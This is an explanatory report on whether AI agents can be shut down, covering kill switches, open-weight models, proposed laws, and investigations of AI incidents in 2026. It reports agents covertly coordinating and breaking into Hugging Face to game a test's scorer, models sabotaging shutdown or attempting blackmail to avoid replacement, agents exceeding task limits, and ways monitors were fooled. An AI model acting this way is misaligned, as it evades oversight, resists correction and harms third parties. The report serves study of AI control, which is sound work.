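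Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitoring may work better against ordinary misbehaviour. But halting an agent quickly doesn't help if nobody has noticed the attack, and half of these attacks went unnoticed even after ten looks.

The best outside evidence in Axios's account is also about monitoring. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic, which has since fixed some of them. This suggests that companies' own tests miss things, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could stop an agent after noticing a problem.

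Businesses can also buy a tool that blocks an agent's access to its accounts. Agent Kill Switch, sold by the software company Salesforce through its subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs, which a model developer can't do. MuleSoft claims that the order to halt "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," but Axios cites no outside test. The tool also presumably works only on credentials that it manages, so at the kitchen firm it would have stopped the blenders only if someone had put the script's login under its control.

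### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop copies that others have downloaded. Each download is a complete copy, and whoever has it can make more. The developer can remove the file from its website, but it doesn't know who has copies. It also can't send commands to their machines, because the model runs without contacting its developer. By contrast, the FBI could tell computers infected with Qakbot to delete the malware because those computers were still contacting a server for instructions.

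Legal measures do not work much better. Some developers publish weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that cannot be revoked as long as users keep to its terms. If a developer used a revocable licence instead, withdrawing it might make continued use unlawful, but someone would still have to find the users and take them to court. The developer can also publish a safer version, but like a security patch, it protects only the people who install it, and some may prefer the old one.

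Companies now publish the weights of large models. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the roughly one trillion weights of its Large 4 model, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI. If someone later discovered a serious danger in Ergo, Amazon could stop offering it, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

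Size limits who can use these copies. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has. Most people who want to run Large 4 will therefore have to rent powerful machines, and the companies that own those machines can refuse. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, where only the owner can stop them.

People mostly give up an old model because a newer one is better or cheaper. The Conficker worm declined slowly in a similar way, as owners replaced infected computers for unrelated reasons. Such replacement reduces the number of copies in use, but people can't rely on it in an emergency.

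### When people depend on a model

Many customers benefit from the fact that nobody can recall the weights. A business with its own copy can decide when to stop using the model, instead of renting access that it can lose when the developer retires the model.

Many users objected strongly when OpenAI removed the GPT-4o model from its ChatGPT chatbot in August 2025, on the day it introduced GPT-5. They had grown attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

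OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off in a day, but it took six months to retire it permanently. The company had all the technical and legal powers of a legacy system's owner, and it backed down for a similar reason. The delay did little harm because GPT-4o's users were not waiting for a dangerous program to stop. But a company that needed to withdraw a popular model urgently would face the same complaints with less time to answer them. Business customers may have stronger grounds for complaint, because a replacement can behave differently and they have to retest their products.

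Developers try to reduce the disruption by giving notice. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model then ends public access but keeps the weights, so the company can restore the model if retiring it was a mistake. That should make it easier to decide to stop a model, but the company has to protect the weights from theft indefinitely.

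### What governments can order

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Their makers have to design them so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and so that it halts in a safe state. Halting in a safe state may be the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files could leave some of them in neither place.

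These duties are not in force yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Many agents will not be covered even then, because a task like ordering blenders does not count as high-risk under the Act.

The Act also covers the general-purpose models behind most agents. The European Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine those that do not comply. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

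The US government has already caused a developer to withdraw two models, using a law with a different purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month and the models returned. The government can therefore get a hosted model switched off quickly, but this method also cut off every American customer.

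In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a more direct power. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the department could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call reports that a company would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A company with no means of shutting its model down would face a separate penalty of up to $2 million a day. Requiring a means of shutdown may matter more than requiring companies to obey orders, because an order achieves little if the company's shutdown system doesn't work, and OpenAI's failed in September.

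The fines may also be too small. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a month of defiance would cost a company up to $600 million, while Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. A company would probably obey anyway to avoid a fight with the government, but the fine alone might not persuade a company that believed it was about to overtake its rivals.

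By December, Congress had three broader proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government could step in:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The authors say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
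- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the staff use them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Policy Gradients, in an article on the July version, described a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

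The SAFE AI Act also has the most direct emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger." The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt but would have no evaluators inside the companies to advise whether it was necessary.

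None of these proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. They may have some Republican help. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much of this legislation, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

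Some states have moved faster, though mainly to require information. CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that make developers adopt plans for managing risk. The Illinois bill also requires them to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and have an outside audit every year. An agent could do a great deal in 72 hours, so these reports are more useful for preventing the next incident than for stopping the current one. In November, California proposed adding emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies.

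The federal shutdown powers target developers, which makes sense for hosted models, because a handful of companies could stop many agents. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own server would be harder to reach, because the government would have to find the business first, and the developer could not tell officials where to look.

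## Have AI agents kept going when people tried to stop them?

Botnets and old government systems persist because of people, but an AI agent might also keep itself running by working around whatever gets in its way. In laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In the real incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents got around restrictions, in one case for weeks, but the companies describe no agent that kept running despite a deliberate attempt to shut it down.

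### The message board at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

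OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the server became an unofficial message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents using the board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

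On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused several evaluations and rebuilt the server, which erased the board. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says the researchers did this without knowing the board existed. On-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders of the July response apparently had not heard about it.

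Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They date the erasure to 6 July. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of new agents, and the first in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 on 8 July, some of these agents were leaving one another messages. Six hours later, one of them started what became the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

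The agents did all this to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the hidden answers without using the intended flaws. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scoring program would check how they got each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

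### Was this a failed takedown?

Someone watching only the server might think that agents kept going after people tried to stop them. A communication channel disappeared, and about two days later another appeared in nearly the same place, much as the seized booter websites reopened within a day or two. The repair also did not fix the underlying causes. OpenAI had closed one security hole and removed stolen credentials, but agents could still misuse the server to leave messages, and those with impossible tasks still had a reason to look for help.

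But nobody had tried to stop the agents. OpenAI approved the restart and launched the new agents itself. The agent that started the main board did not know about the earlier board, so it was not trying to restore anything. OpenAI had put similar agents in a similar situation, and they behaved similarly. Training partly explains this, since OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The better comparison is with the new booters that opened after the police seizures because customers still wanted the service.

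At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process unexpectedly ended the agents' runs. Activity on the board dropped sharply. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the agents still active there. Some noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait or to tell the others.

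Other agents carried on elsewhere, and between 13 and 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. It later quarantined the main model's weights. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent trying to prevent these steps, so the one deliberate shutdown in the incident seems to have worked once the company knew what to shut down. But the agents may have had no warning, in which case their behaviour is little evidence of what they would have done with one.

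### METR's assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the closely related question of whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment and keep it running. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

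METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this means the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at software engineering but much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

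The safeguards were weaker than this conclusion might suggest. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring needed only modest effort to disable or fool it. However, the researcher planned the attacks in private notes that the monitors couldn't read. If the monitors could have read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

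METR's report is the best evidence on whether a company could stop its own agents, because it covers models the public could not examine. The companies also had no right to approve the report. But METR reached its conclusion by judging abilities, past incidents and safeguards. A drill in which staff tried to shut down real uncooperative agents might have gone differently.

The terms of the project also limit what readers can learn from it. Any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left. The companies could remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to the conclusions. METR depends on the companies' goodwill for future access. It says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly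 relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The Hugging Face incident has since given that forecast some support. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without permission, though they were not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started their runs. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

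That investigation had limits. It lasted six days and did not cover events after 13 July, so it missed the shutdown. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators also had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, though about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. They found mistakes in its analysis but no lies, and they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

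### Experiments that warn the model first

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would interfere with a shutdown. In each trial, a model worked through a series of simple maths problems and learned partway through that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the first results in his newsletter, writing that "increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 414*).

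Critics replied that ambiguous instructions could explain some of the results. When a model is given problems to finish and told that it will be interrupted, it is unclear which matters more to the person in charge. A model that misjudges this may disable the shutdown to finish the problems, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Palisade then repeated the experiment with clearer wording. In one version, described in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade told the model to allow the shutdown even if its work was unfinished, and to put this above every other instruction. The models included o3, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4. The clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Barry, 2025), a summary of press coverage, reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of cases. The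 rate varied with the wording.

The critics were therefore partly right. If clearer instructions reduce resistance, unclear ones caused some of the original resistance. But ambiguity doesn't explain well why a model would interfere after reading that shutdown comes before everything else. It also doesn't easily explain why, according to Barry's summary, models resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again, since that detail doesn't affect which instruction comes first.

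In 2025, Anthropic ran simulations with 16 models from several companies. In an article first published by Lawfare, Salib reports that nearly all of them would attempt blackmail or worse to avoid replacement or shutdown. Results for later models look better but are hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it did not publish full results from an expanded version of these tests, because the model's output often mentioned being in a test. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

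Anthropic has since said that it fully removed this kind of behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A 2026 article on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports only "substantial progress" on the original blackmail scenarios, and presents new case studies in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program.

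A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it takes the scenario for fiction and the story seems to call for bad behaviour. METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of this kind when it assessed the four companies. The models in Palisade's experiments are also more than a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Researchers demonstrated in 2026 that agents can copy themselves in test settings, but this does not show how an agent responds when someone tries to stop it.

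### How long it takes to notice

A company can stop an agent only after someone notices that it is doing something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

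In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The gap was closer to three months, though Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating after it found the case.

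An earlier incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a hacking test that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. When Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents, it found three others but missed this one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff discovered it in August, when they were collecting material for METR and noticed that the search had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

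| What happened | Date | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) entered another organisation's systems | January 2026 | August, when Anthropic found the transcripts | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages | 12 May | 19 July, when OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the full activity | 68 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | 9 days |
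| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false murder tip | 18 July | 7 October, when Anthropic told the police | 81 days |

OpenAI's new 35-second halt would not have shortened any of these delays. The delay over the message board was only partly a failure of detection, because staff had seen parts of the activity in May and June but didn't recognise how serious it was or get the information to the people who later rebuilt the server. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

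People cannot count on the agents to alert them. Many of the agents at OpenAI noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

Even a perfect shutdown system could not have stopped the false tip a minute after the agent submitted the form. Companies are therefore trying to intervene before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that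 Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A drive to continue, or a task pursued too far

Researchers and journalists have interpreted these events in two ways. One is that a model treats its own continued operation as something to protect, as in The Week's headline *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. The other is that a model treats a shutdown or other restriction as one more obstacle to finishing its task. Palisade says it has no robust explanation for the resistance it found.

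The Hugging Face incident fits the second reading much better. Agents with a strong drive to keep running should have protected their own runs, but many risked them. Agents on the board asked for volunteers to try experiments that would probably ruin or crash the volunteer's own task, but would give the others useful information. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent that started the main board also passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time left. The project continued, but the agents did not seem to care much which of them worked on it.

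Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives stated in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed an interest in the scoring program or information about it, and 21 in helping the other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. The agents mostly misbehaved on tasks they had no honest way to finish. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that its models had never solved, although these made up only 22% of the test.

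Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its October report is what it calls "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This is persistence at a task, unlike that of a botnet that survives a takedown. In the four hacking-test incidents, Anthropic found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and that some tried to stop. SecurityWeek reports that one model repeatedly tried to abandon its task after it realised it could not reach its target. A model with a strong drive to continue would have little reason to do that.

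Agents can also overreach in everyday use. According to Axios, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and it removed a stranger from the list.

Some behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to finish an assigned task. Models in Palisade's experiments resisted shutdown more when they read that they would never run again. At OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Anthropic traces the blackmail in its simulations to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that is right, the models may have been imitating a familiar character, but they could still do damage if they had access to real systems.

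Agents trying to complete their tasks explains the real incidents well, but the experiments leave some room for a drive to keep running. The difference matters most for prevention. OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. It is also training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. These measures suit an agent that overreaches because it cannot finish its work, but they might do much less against one that valued its own survival.

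The difference matters less to someone trying to stop an agent that is already running. An agent has to keep running to finish its task, so it has a reason to avoid interruption even if it doesn't value running for its own sake. An agent's lack of malice is not very reassuring either. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026). But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions and carried on, in one case because the task was impossible and the other agents were doing the same.

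Developers can't just train agents to give up easily, because persistence also makes them useful. Axios reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem in August after 650 failed ideas. Developers want agents to keep trying when a proof fails but stop when they meet a security barrier. In a hacking test, however, getting past the barrier may be the assigned task.

Better security would help for a while. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on it alone is a "losing battle." She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motivations, will look just as hard for the remaining holes.

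## Could AI agents running outside anyone's control be shut down?

Nobody has reported a large population of AI agents running outside human control, so any answer is a forecast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's research computers, and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. Agents on machines that their developer doesn't control would be harder to stop. If they needed data-centre hardware, its owners could probably switch them off. If they could run on ordinary computers, governments could probably keep their numbers down but might never find every copy.

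### METR's 2024 analysis

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) was an early statement of the problem. In it, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered agents that copy themselves without human direction, and saw no decisive barrier to such agents becoming very numerous. But METR's researchers disagreed about how likely this was.

Several obstacles can together stop most attempts even if none is decisive alone. If agents have to get past five obstacles and have a 70% chance with each, an attempt succeeds only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The chance that at least one attempt succeeds also depends on how many there are and whether they fail for the same reasons. With 20 independent attempts, that chance is about 97%. The extra attempts add little if a single good defence would stop all 20.

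Since then, agents have become more capable. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave five leading models 86 tasks related to self-replication. It found no credible threat, but the models succeeded at many of the skills involved and were improving rapidly. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported that models could copy themselves in tests. METR's assessment of four AI companies that spring found that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not defend it against a determined effort to shut it down. None of these findings show how long copies would last on machines whose owners were trying to remove them.

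### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that such agents could become numerous, because a large operation is easier to detect than a small one. Suppose the owner of each site running rogue agents has a 1% chance per week of noticing them. A single site would probably go unnoticed for more than a year, but a thousand sites would produce about ten discoveries a week, and investigators could use what they learned from each one to look for the rest.

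The agents would also need someone else's computers, and most computing power costs money. Companies that supply computing power can refuse service, as can banks and other businesses. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing websites. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of agents, so that a bank or airline could turn away any agent not on it. Registered agents might also have to report unregistered ones. The paper acknowledges that a register wouldn't stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto their own hardware, though it would reduce what the copy could get from others.

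Sceptics add that AI companies have far more computing power than rogue agents are likely to get, so defenders could use stronger models to find security flaws and remove intruders. This argument is convincing for a well-run data centre, where the hardware is valuable and the staff would notice if part of it stopped earning money. It is less convincing for computers like those that stayed infected with Conficker for years, because somebody still has to install a patch even if a stronger model can write it in minutes.

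### The hardware limit

A botnet's software is small enough to run on any home computer, or even a web camera. A capable AI model is very large. Mistral's Large 4, which has a trillion weights, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. AI processors in data centres often have 80 gigabytes each, so the model needs 13 of them (1,000 / 80 = 12.5), plus some extra memory for the work in progress.

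At $2 an hour each, renting 13 of these processors would cost about $228,000 a year. One set can serve many agents at once, so the cost per agent may be much lower. But the operation needs at least one full set, and whoever owns the set can unplug it. No single video recorder or router in the botnets of March 2026 could hold even a small fraction of such a model.

The reply is that smaller models keep improving. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Training is a different task from running a model, but the two are related. Developers have tended to increase a model's size and its training data together, so the size needed for a given ability falls roughly with the square root of the computation. On that assumption, the trillion-weight model's abilities would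 fit on smaller hardware after:

| Yearly fall in training computation | One 80-gigabyte processor | A home computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

The range is wide, and the square-root rule is only approximate. Some abilities also might not fit into a small model. Still, the hardware limit looks temporary. By the time it disappears, defenders will have much better models too, so the sceptics may still be right that rogue agents would stay few. But their argument gives much more reason to think that rogue agents could be contained than that they could all be removed.

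Complete removal is also hard to confirm. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's weights an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves many copies on many machines, and a government cannot easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all. No one has the authority to order a worldwide cleanup, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once uncontrolled agents have spread across many organisations' systems, no party can enforce a shutdown on all of them. National governments would face the same limit, since a judge's warrant applies only in the judge's own country.

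### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It assesses three options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone. Vermeer works at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government.

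**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics below. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless metal building reduces the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-protected buildings. The power grid may be more vulnerable, so the attack could stop some AI systems by cutting off their electricity. The outage would also cut power to the people trying to respond. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

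**Shutting down the internet.** This could stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

- Large network companies could stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The organisations at the top of the domain name system could stop answering. There are only 12 of them, nine with headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most feasible of the three. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most names would go on working for about a day, and an AI system might not need names at all.
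- People could disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 undersea cables, active or planned, and by one count more than 1,500 such buildings, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time.

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every copy of an agent running on its own machine. People would have to find and remove all the copies without the internet to help them coordinate. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose a service they depend on.

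**Specialised AI.** Defenders could release programs that spread from machine to machine. One kind would use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres to run on. But nobody has built them. Tight human control might leave a program too limited to win, but giving it more freedom might let it get out of control too. Even if the defenders succeeded, they would have to remove their own program from millions of machines.

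Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. The analysis is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which are the measures most likely to work early on, when the copies are few and their locations are known. The paper is therefore weak evidence that a few copies would be unstoppable, though it does give good reason to act early.

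### What officials lacked in a rehearsal

RAND also rehearsed such a crisis in four two-hour exercises, each with different participants, held over two months starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were mostly policy analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

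In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Participants most urgently needed to work out who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict around Taiwan, but if it was an AI agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, and a wrong guess in the first week might have cost them the cooperation they needed in the second week.

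Participants also lacked:

- a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and an estimate of the harm that disconnecting it would do
- a way to shut down selected machines, which would need the help of the companies that make and run them
- experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, since most such people work for private companies
- communications that would still be trustworthy if the agents had got into the telephone network
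- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
- an existing private channel to the Chinese government for this kind of emergency
- a plan

By the second half of the exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because RAND had told them that the agents were already everywhere. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, since most of what was missing would also be missing in a milder crisis. It is not evidence that agents could spread that far. Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences at essential services and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

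### Tracking the chips

A government that wanted to switch off agents in data centres would first have to know where the data centres were and what hardware they contained. This is fairly manageable at present. Barnett writes that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because a government can track them from the factory.

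Barnett and colleagues list measures that could support a halt to dangerous AI activities, and rate how ready each one was in 2025. "High" means that no technical obstacle remained, "medium" that the measure needed significant work, and "low" that it lacked even a working prototype. They distinguish three capacities: restricting the training of models, restricting later modifications to them, and restricting their use. For agents that are already running, the third is the important one. These are some of the measures that bear on it:

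| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting the work that data centres do | High |
| Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Building chips that report their own location | Low |
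| Building chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low |

The measures that were ready in 2025 mostly concern large data centres. According to the same paper, shutting agents down would be relatively straightforward if they ran only there. For agents spread across personal computers, it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible. The paper also says that finding the machines could be "very difficult or effectively impossible."

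Training also happens in large data centres, and it is much easier to restrict. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while a small cluster can run the finished model. An inspector would easily notice a building with 100,000 processors, but a set of 13 fits in a couple of cabinets. Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of planning to contain them afterwards.

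Tracking chips is likely to get harder. Smugglers already move chips across borders without records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Governments may refuse to count the chips in their own military data centres, or to let a rival's inspectors check. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Unlike missiles, however, AI chips are in demand from ordinary businesses everywhere.

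### Chips that need permission to run

Authorities could use tracking to locate a chip but not to stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation, or "operating license." According to Axios, the centre believes versions of the technology already exist but need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic, rating usage controls built into chips as low in readiness.

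Suppose each licence lasts 30 days. If the authorities discovered rogue agents on a group of chips, they could refuse to renew the licences, and the chips would stop within a month without anyone entering the building. A month is a long time in an emergency, so the authorities might prefer licences that last a day. But then a fault in the licensing service could stop every chip in the country within a day, including those used by hospitals. Whoever controlled the service could also switch off a political opponent's computers, or a foreign country's.

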